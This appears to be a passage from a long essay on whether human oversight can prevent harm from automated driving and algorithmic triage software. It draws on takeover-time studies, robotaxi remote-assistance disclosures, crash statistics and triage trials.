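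The assumption that people can take over at a moment's notice is about self-control, and the last of the seven assumptions is that overseers have fitting intentions. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, software produced debt notices by comparing welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, and staff were supposed to review them. Management set targets that favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and many staff processed them without a proper review. The EDPS thinks the staff had the power and understanding to intervene, at least in theory. If so, a regulator that checked only whether staff could override the software and had been trained would have missed the problem.

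The remaining three assumptions are that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it, that humans and machines work better together than apart, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects. The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failure, so they show that each assumption can be false, but not how often.

### What is hard to test

A hospital that wants to avoid these assumptions has to test its own arrangements. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a summer 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Participants proposed measuring how many faulty outputs overseers detect and override, how long they take, how heavy their mental workload is, and how well the system performs with and without them.

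Some of this is straightforward in a laboratory but difficult in a hospital. Suppose software makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 patients and a nurse checks 50 patients a shift. The nurse would see one such error every 20 shifts on average. A test that hides ten errors among 50 cases would take an afternoon, but it would measure how well nurses do when errors are common. They might be much less vigilant when errors are rare. The seminar's working group on technical challenges therefore stressed long-term evaluation as well as simulation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most existing research is either conceptual or based on narrow, mostly artificial tasks.

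A hospital also can't judge oversight by how busy or confident its nurses seem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising AI agents that write software. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Checking a patient is different from checking code, but a nurse could take a pulse, look at the screen and feel sure without asking the question that would have revealed a problem.

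Even perfect measurements wouldn't settle whether oversight is good enough. The seminar's legal working group concluded that any threshold for this requires a normative judgement. A hospital whose nurses catch 40% of the software's dangerous errors might reasonably accept that rate if the software alone were already safer than nurses alone, and reject it if the software were much worse.

### When there is no time to meet the conditions

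The main objection to requiring effective control is that it may be impossible at the speed or volume that made automation attractive. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that operators often have to decide without a full picture of the situation or the consequences. Getting that picture would take a long time, which is why institutions use AI to help operators.

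However, volume and speed are different problems. If an emergency department sees 200 patients a day, giving the nurse five more minutes with each takes about 17 hours of work. A hospital could pay for those hours, though the nurses could have spent them treating people. No budget will let a safety operator consider the options in 0.2 seconds. The objection therefore shows that effective control takes more money and staff time in triage, but that it may be impossible for an overseer in emergency braking.

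Defenders can reply that people should exercise control earlier, when they design the system and decide where to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition allows this, since a system may track the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's, and may trace back to any of them. Aviation already works partly this way. Collision avoidance systems can steer an aircraft out of another's path, and pilots defer to them by default in a split-second emergency. People decided on that policy in advance, along with the exceptions in which a pilot should override the system.

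Earlier control can also be more effective. The Uber operator had 0.2 seconds after the warning, but a designer could have programmed the car to slow down for anything it failed to classify consistently, which would have given it several seconds to do so. This rule might have caused problems of its own, such as sudden braking for a plastic bag, but engineers can test for those before the car carries anyone.

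Testing has limits, though. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers can't list every possible failure of an AI agent in advance, so people have to supervise it while it runs. The paper is about general-purpose agents. A robotaxi has a narrower job, but its designers can't foresee everything on a public road either. The EDPS thinks oversight during operation may be the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect.

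A company could combine the two. The Dagstuhl working group on driving considered a remote overseer who is responsible for a fleet but doesn't watch it continuously. The cars make time-critical decisions themselves and refer other difficult situations to the overseer, who can choose a route or put a car into a safe state. The group asked whether a safe state always exists. If not, designers have to decide beforehand what a car should do when every option is dangerous.

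Control over design and deployment is human control, but it doesn't by itself put a human in the loop or even on the loop. Chiodo and colleagues exclude human input during training and development from their definition, and use "human in command" for people who determine how a system works at a high level. Langer and colleagues describe oversight as monitoring and intervening, typically while the system runs, and say that good design and training make oversight possible.

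A hospital that tested its triage software thoroughly would have exercised some control over it. But if nobody had the power to correct the category the software assigned to a patient, the hospital would still fall short of Article 14 once that article applies.

It also matters to patients. Careful design might have prevented the death of the man with the aching jaw, but designers who never saw him can't answer his daughter's questions about his case.

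## Whether a human can prevent harm in an automated vehicle

A person supervising an automated car can help only by taking over in time. A pedestrian in front of the car may have two seconds, whereas the man with the aching jaw waited two hours, long enough for somebody to look at him. Researchers have often measured how long it takes people to take over, mostly in driving simulators.

### How long a takeover takes

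Suppose a car is driving itself at 70 mph on a motorway, and a lorry has stopped in its lane. The software sounds an alarm if it detects that it can't handle the situation, but if it hasn't detected the lorry, the driver has to spot the danger without an alarm. Either way, the driver must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose between braking and steering, get their hands and feet to the controls, and act.

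Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies that measured how long drivers took to respond, from the alarm or the first sign of danger to their first action. The average was 2.72 seconds. At 70 mph (31.3 metres per second), the car travels about 85 metres in that time.

| Situation in the experiments | Average takeover time | Distance travelled at 70 mph |
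|---|---|---|
| Urgent, such as a collision within eight seconds | 2.25 seconds | 70 metres |
| All situations | 2.72 seconds | 85 metres |
| Driver holding a phone or other device | 3.61 seconds | 113 metres |
| Not urgent | 3.95 seconds | 124 metres |

The car only starts to slow down at the end of that distance. If it brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it needs another 70 metres to stop, so the average driver needs about 155 metres in all. The warning in Uber's fatal 2018 crash came 0.2 seconds before impact, and a car at motorway speed covers 6 metres in that time.

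These averages may overstate how quickly drivers can take over. Crashes depend on the slowest reactions, and the averages leave out people who never reacted at all. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over, and most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions. A driver on a real motorway may never have taken over before. But people in a simulator don't fear for their lives, so drivers may react faster on the road.

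A driver can take over quickly and still drive badly. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. A real emergency could explain both the quick reaction and the crash, so this doesn't show that reacting quickly is dangerous.

More warning would help. According to earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise, a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, and ten seems adequate. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) cites American road-design guidance that allows drivers 200 to 400 metres at about 60 mph, or roughly 7 to 15 seconds, to perceive something unusual and respond.

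At 70 mph, a car travels 313 metres in ten seconds. A car that can identify a stopped lorry at that distance can also brake by itself with room to spare. Asking a person to take over is therefore most useful for problems that the car can foresee but can't solve, such as confusing roadworks or missing lane markings. If the car fails to recognise an emergency, the person can intervene only if they are already watching the road.

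### Why a better car can make a worse supervisor

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people find this so hard in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the rare cases that were too difficult to automate. When one comes up, the operator is out of practice because the machine has been doing the routine work. The operator is also supposed to watch for failures, but people can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on something where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

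Goodall reports that, according to people close to Google's early self-driving project, its car could travel 50,000 miles on freeways without anyone needing to intervene. At 60 mph, that takes about 830 hours. A safety operator working 40 hours a week would go about five months without needing to intervene, and would then have to react within a couple of seconds.

Improving the software could therefore leave road users no safer, at least for a while. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance and its wary driver catches 90 of them, so 10 cause harm. Better software cuts the errors to 20, but the driver now trusts the car and catches only 8, so 12 cause harm. These numbers are invented. If the software made only 5 errors, road users would be safer than in either case, even if the driver caught none. Relying on human supervision is riskiest between these stages, when errors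 are too rare to keep the driver attentive but still common enough that the car needs a driver.

Some evidence suggests that drivers of partly automated cars pay less attention to the road. Goodall describes an early test-track study in which they looked away from the road more than a control group and did more reading and other tasks. Countermeasures against distraction reduced this somewhat. The study is more than a decade old, and its participants knew they were in an experiment, so it is a poor guide to how often today's drivers look away.

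The takeover experiments give a better estimate of how much inattention delays a driver. When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same studies, holding a device added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers took to take over, during which a car at motorway speed travels 42 metres. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, though only a few studies tested this. A camera pointed at the driver can detect a phone or closed eyes, but it may not detect that a driver looking at the road is thinking about something else.

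### The driver and the safety operator

A driver supervising their own car and a paid operator in a robotaxi can both change anything the car does once they reach the controls. Takeovers took an average of 2.14 seconds in the experiments where people were supposed to keep watching the road, and 2.80 seconds in those where they were allowed to look away.

The paid operator has some advantages over the driver. A company can train its operators, ban phones and limit shifts, and the effect of practice in the experiments suggests that training could save time. People also responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers over inventing new kinds of alarm. But the operator has to concentrate all day, not just for the length of a journey as the driver does.

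The operator cannot tell whether the car is about to act by itself. Suppose a child runs into the road 40 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second. Hard braking takes about 13 metres, so the operator or the car must start braking within the first 27 metres, which the car covers in two seconds. If the operator waits one second to see whether the car reacts, one second is left to start braking.

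An operator who is poised to brake might do so just in time. In one experiment, people who had to brake at an obvious red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. An operator who took 2.25 seconds, the average urgent takeover time, would be too late even without waiting to see whether the car brakes. Operators could brake at the first sight of any child, but then they would often brake for children the car had already detected, and a driver following too closely might hit the car from behind.

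Operators are much more likely to prevent harm when an error unfolds slowly. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and a robotaxi doing 25 mph takes about nine seconds to reach a bus 100 metres ahead. An attentive operator would have time to see the bus, notice that the taxi wasn't slowing, and brake.

International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that federal regulators are investigating whether Waymo's software fix worked, after its robotaxis reportedly kept illegally passing stopped school buses. The investigation covers nearly 2,900 vehicles. These incidents are a good example for supporters of the Minneapolis ordinance, because a monitor with access to the brakes could have prevented at least some of them. It is less certain that a monitor would still be alert after weeks of uneventful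 driving.

### The remote assistant

A driverless robotaxi can still send a request for help to a person elsewhere. Much of what is public about this remote assistance comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven companies 14 questions in February 2026.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its remote assistants offer information or advice, much as a dispatcher does for a human driver. The truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla gives its remote workers more power, as the table shows. The table combines the companies' letters with the inquiry's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

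| Company | What the remote worker can do | One-way delay in the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | Usually 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Tesla | Advise the car, change its path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a path; specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | Typically 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
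| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 milliseconds at worst |

When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it might drive around, it sends a question to an available agent whom the company has certified for that type of request. The agent looks at the scene and answers or proposes a path, which the car can reject. In its letter to the senator, Waymo says the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds". The car remains in control throughout and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. Waymo adds that these requests aren't designed to help the car avoid collisions in real time.

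Waymo also has too few agents to watch every car constantly. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If they divided their attention evenly, each car would get about 1.4 seconds a minute.

Markey's office worries about connection delays, especially since about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a limit for remote advice. The delay is probably a minor problem for advice. A car at 30 mph travels about 3 metres in 250 milliseconds, compared with 67 metres in the five seconds an agent might need to understand the scene. The delay will matter more in California, where manufacturers must use remote drivers from July 2028.

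Remote assistants handle one request after another, so they don't have the safety operator's problem of waiting months for something to happen. But they arrive in the middle of an unfamiliar situation and have seconds to make sense of it. Fatigue could also affect them, since Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, though with breaks and a system for reporting tiredness.

Remote workers can mostly prevent harm that develops slowly. A car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a crash or block an ambulance, and a remote worker who gets it moving can reduce that risk. After a collision, Waymo's response team deals with the police and arranges towing.

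Remote assistants can also cause harm. The companies told Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. But according to his office, federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car that checks only whether following advice would make it hit something might not reject advice to pass a school bus if the road beside the bus is clear.

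One incident doesn't show how often such advice is wrong, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Markey favours tighter regulation and the companies want room to expand, so both have a stake in how the public understands this work. To judge whether remote assistants reduce harm overall, an outsider would need the number of requests, the share of answers that changed what the car did, and the results of those changes. Waymo withholds the first two as trade secrets.

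### What driverless crash records show

In its February letter, Waymo claimed that over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. If this is roughly right, the cars achieved a very large safety benefit without an operator on board.

The figure is the company's own. The letter gives no crash counts or margin of error and refers readers to Waymo's safety reports for details. Comparing city taxis with human drivers in the same areas is better than comparing them with drivers nationwide. However, the human average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while texting, so the advantage over a sober and attentive driver is presumably smaller.

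The mileage is also too low to show much about deaths, because they are rare. Goodall uses national figures for 2009, when one vehicle was involved in a fatal crash for every 65 million miles driven. A fleet as safe as those drivers would average about two fatal crashes in 127 million miles and would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of having none, so even a record of no fatal crashes over that distance would be weak evidence that a fleet is safer. Goodall cites a calculation that a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that its rate of fatal crashes is lower than human drivers'. Waymo now drives over four million miles a week, so it may not lack the mileage for long.

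Crash totals leave out some harms. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone has put children at risk, but it doesn't add to the injury count. Totals can also hide a change in who gets hurt. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a system could reduce crashes overall while moving risk from people inside cars to pedestrians and cyclists.

These figures don't measure the effect of adding an operator, because they compare driverless cars with human drivers, not with the same cars carrying an operator. Suppose ordinary drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance and driverless taxis have 10, in line with Waymo's figure. An operator could prevent at most those 10. If 6 of them happen too fast for anyone to react, the operator prevents 2 of the other 4, and a mistaken takeover causes a new one, the total falls from 10 to 9.

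If the operator's wages make the service too expensive to run and its passengers go by ordinary car instead, the total rises to 100. Only the ratio of 10 to 100 comes from Waymo's claim, and the other details are invented, but the example shows why an operator's cost could affect safety more than the operator's skill. The rule looks much better if the operator prevents most of the remaining crashes, or if the driverless cars are less safe than Waymo says.

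A fair way to test whether operators prevent harm would be to take each occasion when one stepped in and simulate what the car would have done alone. This would show both the crashes operators prevented and the takeovers that only added risk. Comparing test miles driven with and without an operator would be less fair and wouldn't settle the question, because companies tend to put operators in cars with new software or in new cities, where errors are more likely. Google's cars had covered more than 435,000 miles by April 2013 with one crash, which Google said happened under human control. But test drivers had to step in whenever they saw a hazard, so that record reflects both the drivers and the software.

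### Crashes that leave no time to choose

In some crashes, every option hurts someone. In an example from Goodall, an automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can swerve off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which will probably cause a worse collision.

If the car and the bus are approaching each other at 55 mph each, the gap between them shrinks by 49 metres every second. An urgent takeover takes 2.25 seconds on average, and in that time the gap shrinks by 111 metres. A driver might grab the wheel in time, but could hardly compare what each option would do to the people in both vehicles.

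The car follows rules that its engineers set in advance. In a simple version that Goodall describes, the software takes each manoeuvre, multiplies the severity of every possible outcome by its probability, and adds up the results. It then picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The table applies this method to the bridge, using invented severity scores.

| Manoeuvre | Expected harm in the car | Expected harm in the bus | Total | Total if harm in the bus counts double |
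|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve off the bridge | 10 | 0 | **10** | **10** |
| Hit the bus head-on | 4 | 4 | **8** | **12** |
| Squeeze past, with a 90% chance of a crash scoring 6 in each vehicle | 5.4 | 5.4 | **10.8** | **16.2** |

The software hits the bus if it weights everyone equally, but drives its own passengers off the bridge if it gives double weight to people outside the car. Estimating the probabilities is the hardest technical task, but the moral decision is how much weight to give each person.

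Philosophers have argued for decades about when someone may redirect a danger from several people to one, without agreeing on a justification. Hölzer thinks designers should avoid most of this problem by making cars brake, and not swerve, by default. Hölzer also thinks the thought experiments exaggerate what cars can do. Goodall, writing about much more advanced cars, points out that at highway speeds braking combined with swerving often works better than braking alone. A braking rule would thus make cars more predictable to other road users but sometimes lead to a worse crash. It is still a moral rule, because it favours people outside the car's path over people in it.

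Another approach is to ask the public. The Moral Machine Experiment, an online survey, collected nearly 40 million responses to dilemmas of this kind, and respondents tended to prefer saving the young over the old. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, shares John Harris's doubts about popular opinion as a moral guide and objects to using the results to test whether a car behaves ethically.

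A German government ethics commission rejected that preference in 2017. Its rules for automated driving prohibit software from choosing between people in an unavoidable crash by personal features such as age or sex. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, but allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the rules, people who help create the risk must not sacrifice those who don't. This seems to prohibit the car in Goodall's example from saving its passengers by driving into a pedestrian on the pavement.

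The commission also held that designers can't program an ethically indisputable answer to a genuine dilemma, such as choosing between one life and another. But the car will do something when the bus veers towards it, so the manufacturer has to choose a response anyway. The manufacturer can at least debate, test and publish that choice in advance.

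## Whether a human can prevent harm in algorithmic triage

Unlike a safety operator, a triage nurse who doubts the software's decision usually has time to change it before anyone comes to harm. In nine emergency departments in Shanghai, software already uses the patient's vital signs and complaint to recommend one of four urgency levels to the nurse, according to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*.

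A nurse who reviews an algorithm's triage categories can correct mistakes but can also change categories that were right. Whether review makes patients safer depends on how often each happens.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose the software gives the wrong category to a share *e* of patients. The nurse corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also spoils a share *f* of the categories that were right. For every N patients, the software alone makes eN errors. With the nurse, ecN of them disappear and (1 − e)fN new ones appear. Review therefore lowers the number of errors only if

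**e × c > (1 − e) × f**

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 patients, assuming the software is wrong 5% of the time and the nurse corrects 40% of its errors.

| | Nurse spoils 1% of correct categories | Nurse spoils 3% of correct categories |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software alone | 50 | 50 |
| Errors the nurse corrects | 20 | 20 |
| Errors the nurse adds | 9.5 | 28.5 |
| Errors that remain | 39.5 | 58.5 |
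| Effect of review | 10.5 fewer | 8.5 more |

The break-even point is f = 2.1%, where the nurse wrongly overrides about one in 48 of the software's correct categories. Above that rate, a nurse who catches two in five of its errors still makes triage worse overall.

Better software makes the test harder to pass. If the software were wrong 20% of the time, the same nurse could wrongly change up to 10% of its correct categories before review did more harm than good. If it were wrong only 1% of the time, the limit would be 0.4%, or about one in 250. A hospital that upgrades its software therefore can't assume that its old review procedure still helps.

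*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, gives under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* cites error rates of 14.5% to 33% in emergency departments where people use standard triage scales. These figures come from different patients and different definitions of an error, so they don't show whether software or nurses are more accurate.

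The formula also counts every error equally, though sending a man with a heart attack to the waiting room is usually much worse than seeing a sprained ankle too soon. A hospital can account for this by multiplying the number of errors a nurse corrects by their average severity, and likewise for the errors a nurse adds. In the right-hand column of the table, the nurse corrects 20 errors and adds 28.5, so review still reduces harm if the corrected errors are on average more than about 1.4 times as serious as the new ones. A cautious nurse could easily achieve that by moving doubtful patients up the queue.

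In a full waiting room, though, over-triaging ten people could delay care for someone who is dangerously ill. Under-triage also does not always lead to injury. In one study covered by the primary-care review, the software under-triaged 14 of 126 cases, but none of them involved life-threatening symptoms.

### How automation bias lowers the correction rate

Automation bias reduces *c*, since a nurse who trusts the software catches fewer of its errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. A nurse makes a commission error by accepting the software's low priority rating for a patient who looks grey and is sweating, and an omission error by not examining a patient because the software gave no warning. The paper also mentions a randomised study in which a language model's wrong advice misled physicians.

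The clearest figures come from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

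If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the main part of the experiment, accepting every suggestion would produce 300 errors in 1,000 mammograms. The last column applies each group's accuracy to the same 1,000 mammograms, which gives a rough indication of whether review helped.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Errors per 1,000 after review |
|---|---|---|---|
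| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 383 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 357 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 287 |

Only the very experienced radiologists would have done better than the imaginary software, and only slightly. The less experienced groups accepted most of the bad suggestions but also disagreed with about a fifth of the good ones. Automation bias is therefore only part of the problem, because a reviewer who trusts the software too much in some cases can trust it too little in others.

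The figures don't transfer directly to triage, because radiologists often disagree about mammogram categories and real screening software is unlikely to be wrong so often. But they show that a hospital can't use a senior clinician's correction rate in the formula if a new nurse will be checking the algorithm.

An obvious remedy is to have the software show the basis for its estimates. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, tested this with 32 physicians at a hospital in Vienna. Each physician had four hours to assess 59 critically ill patients from their records. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of surviving with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, revised their own if they wished, and decided whether to admit the patient or give only palliative care.

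The physicians believed that there were two AI systems, one of which explained its estimates. In fact both gave the same predefined number, and the explanation was a chart with randomly generated values. Laxar and colleagues measured how far the advice moved each physician:

**weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)**

If a physician first estimates 60%, the computer's estimate is 30%, and the physician settles on 50%, the weight given to the computer's estimate is 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. The median weight in the experiment was also 0.33. It was 0.31 with explanations and 0.35 without, which was not a significant difference. Yet when Laxar and colleagues later asked how much they had trusted each system, the physicians rated the one with explanations 7 out of 10 and the other 4.

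In 30% of cases the physicians ignored the advice, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway towards it. Moving halfway is a poor way to catch errors. If the true chance of survival is 60% and the computer wrongly estimates 20%, a physician who first estimated 60% ends up at 40%. Such a shift can greatly change a borderline patient's chance of admission. In the study's statistical model, a patient with a final survival estimate of about 50% had an even chance of admission, and one rated four percentage points higher had a chance of about 64%.

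Laxar and colleagues measured how much the computer's advice influenced physicians' estimates, not how accurate those estimates were, so the advice may have improved some of them. But many physicians changed their estimates after seeing the computer's, even though they had first made their own, which is often suggested as a protection against automation bias.

Nurses may not read an AI agent's explanations during triage. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), experienced ambulance nurses triaged simulated pandemic patients with an AI agent's help. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, though they called them useful afterwards. This may have been because they were under time pressure or trusted the agent too much.

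### What trials of assisted triage have found

Some evidence about reviewers comes from outside medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when they were less accurate. Hospitals usually buy triage software hoping it will be more accurate than their staff. If it is, these results suggest that human review may make decisions worse than the software's alone.

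A later study of emergency departments found something similar. Nurses at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York predicted during triage whether each patient would need admission, and researchers compared their predictions with a machine-learning model's over 46,912 visits in late 2024. According to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's brought no improvement. But admission isn't the same as urgency. A patient with a broken hip will be admitted but can often wait longer than someone with a severe allergic reaction, who may go home that evening.

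The most informative trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), studied decisions at two Swedish dispatch centres when one ambulance became free and several non-emergency patients were waiting. In a random half of these situations, the dispatcher saw which patient a machine-learning model ranked as most at risk. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and could choose a different patient. A choice counted as correct if no other patient in the group turned out to have worse vital signs on a standard score.

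| Who chose, over 1,245 situations | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice (calculated) | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the model | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers who saw the model's choice | 68.3% |
| The model, if dispatchers had always followed it (calculated) | 72.2% |

The model helped the dispatchers, but their overrides seem to have made the final choices less accurate than the model's own. In every 1,000 situations, the dispatchers made 317 wrong choices, whereas always following the model would have led to 278. They overrode it about 191 times. Since those overrides added 39 errors overall, they can have corrected at most 76 of the model's 278 mistakes, so *c* was no higher than about 27%.

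Dispatchers also made little use of the model's confidence rating. The model would have been right in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, yet dispatchers followed it about equally often in both. Spangler and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had decided only the low-confidence situations and left the rest to the model, 71.8% of choices would have been correct. In this setting, limiting review to low-confidence situations would have saved staff time without losing much accuracy, but dispatchers still wouldn't have improved on the model.

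The trial doesn't establish that dispatchers should always follow the model. The result is statistically fragile. Spangler and colleagues say that changing just the random seed used to fill in missing data could determine whether the benefit of showing dispatchers the advice was significant. They also calculated the effect of always following the model only after the trial. More importantly, dispatchers had already excluded situations in which local facts mattered, such as a patient lying outdoors who might develop hypothermia, or one who already had healthcare staff at their side. The model took no part in those decisions. The trial therefore measured what human judgement added without many of the cases where it was most likely to help.

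An earlier trial shows that accurate software may achieve nothing if people don't act on it. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) found that a model analysing emergency calls recognised cardiac arrests better than dispatchers did, but that alerting the dispatchers did not significantly improve their recognition. Blomberg and colleagues wished they had trained the dispatchers more. They also wanted fewer false alarms, so the dispatchers may have had some reason to be sceptical.

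Studies inside emergency departments are more favourable but harder to interpret. *What if AI ran ER triage?* describes research led from Yale and Johns Hopkins in which nurses who saw a model's recommendation became better at recognising patients who needed surgery, intensive care or admission. The researchers caution that the nurses who agreed with the software most often may have been better clinicians already. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* compared an AI-supported system with two standard scales in 18,000 patients, and linked the AI system to shorter waits and fewer medical errors. The paper says a randomising algorithm assigned the patients, but it also calls its design observational and says the results can't establish cause.

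In some studies, people triage more accurately than AI. The European Society for Emergency Medicine's press release *Doctors and nurses are better than AI at triaging patients* (2025) reports research from Vilnius in which clinicians were more accurate overall. However, the AI was better than nurses at identifying the most urgent patients, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Triaging patients*. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (2026), Narang, Addo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose language model, pairs of clinical notes drawn from 228,104 children's visits, and it picked the sicker child 73% of the time. It did better when one child was much sicker than the other, but nurses would need the least help with those pairs.

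Most of this research examines whether software helps nurses, but evaluating a rule that requires human approval means finding out whether nurses improve on the software's decisions. A hospital could start by recording the software's category, the nurse's final category, and the patient's eventual diagnosis. But if a nurse moves a patient up the queue and prompt treatment prevents a collapse, the patient's good recovery may make the nurse's decision look unnecessary. To reduce this problem, clinicians could review a sample of cases without knowing which category came from the software.

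### Errors of fact and disagreements about value

The formula works only if each decision can be compared with a correct answer. In emergency triage, that answer often becomes known later. For example, a blood test can show that the man with the aching jaw had a heart attack, so his low priority was a mistake.

Choosing between two patients for one ventilator is different because doctors can later check whether they predicted each patient's chance of survival well, but not whether they should have preferred the patient with more years ahead, the one who had waited longer, or neither. If people reasonably disagree about whom to prefer, *e* has no agreed value, and nobody can say whether a human reviewer improved the decision or made it worse.

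The same fact about a patient can inform a prediction or a value judgement. Physicians in Laxar and colleagues' study said that the patient's age influenced them most, followed by living situation. A physician may consider age because they predict that an older patient is less likely to survive intensive care, which the hospital can compare with what happens, or because they believe younger people deserve the bed for having lived less of their lives, which is a value judgement. The physician may write "age 81" in the notes in either case, so the notes may not show which reason they had.

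Software can also contain value judgements that look like facts. The Swedish dispatch model predicted four things about each patient: abnormal findings when the ambulance arrived, urgent transport to hospital, treatment by the crew, and either admission within three days or death within 30. Spangler and colleagues combined these in the ratio 4:2:1:1 so that the result would behave like the standard vital-signs score. That is a sensible aim, but a service that gave more weight to deaths might send the ambulance to someone else, even with the same predictions.

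### An experiment with simulated pandemic patients

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, studied decisions that mixed facts and values. In February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds, they asked 21 people without medical training to play a doctor in a pandemic. Each participant had three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and unlimited places for treatment at home. Patients kept arriving, and the participant had to allocate 16 of them under each of four arrangements:

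- **Alone:** the participant decided without help.
- **Advice:** an AI agent gave statistics and a recommendation, and the participant decided.
- **Divided work:** the participant assigned some patients to the agent, which handed back those it scored almost equally and warned the participant when it couldn't give someone the preferred level of care.
- **Instructions in advance:** the agent applied the participant's stated values and decided every case by itself.

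Participants followed the official guidelines most often when they divided the work with the agent, and next most often when it advised them. They followed them least often when working alone, and the agent working from instructions did not do significantly better. More simulated patients also survived when participants and the agent shared the task in either way. Participants felt less moral strain when the agent decided everything.

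This may be weaker evidence for keeping a human in the loop than it looks, because the agent did not plan for later patients. It gave an intensive-care bed to any patient who scored high enough until the beds ran out. Many participants seem to have planned ahead, putting a severely ill but fit patient on the ward to save a bed for someone worse. If that explains the result, the humans did better because they expected more patients, and software could be programmed to do the same.

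The comparison with participants working alone is weaker still. Everyone worked alone first, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice. Participants tried the arrangements with the agent in random order, which makes comparisons between those arrangements fairer.

It's also unclear what counted as a mistake. One expert, a current or former ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience, assessed each patient separately without knowing how many beds were free. A participant who sensibly saved a bed could therefore be judged to have broken the guidelines. A health model determined whether patients survived, but van den Bosch and colleagues built it for the simulation and don't claim it is medically valid. They acknowledge that the right answer in such situations is often ambiguous.

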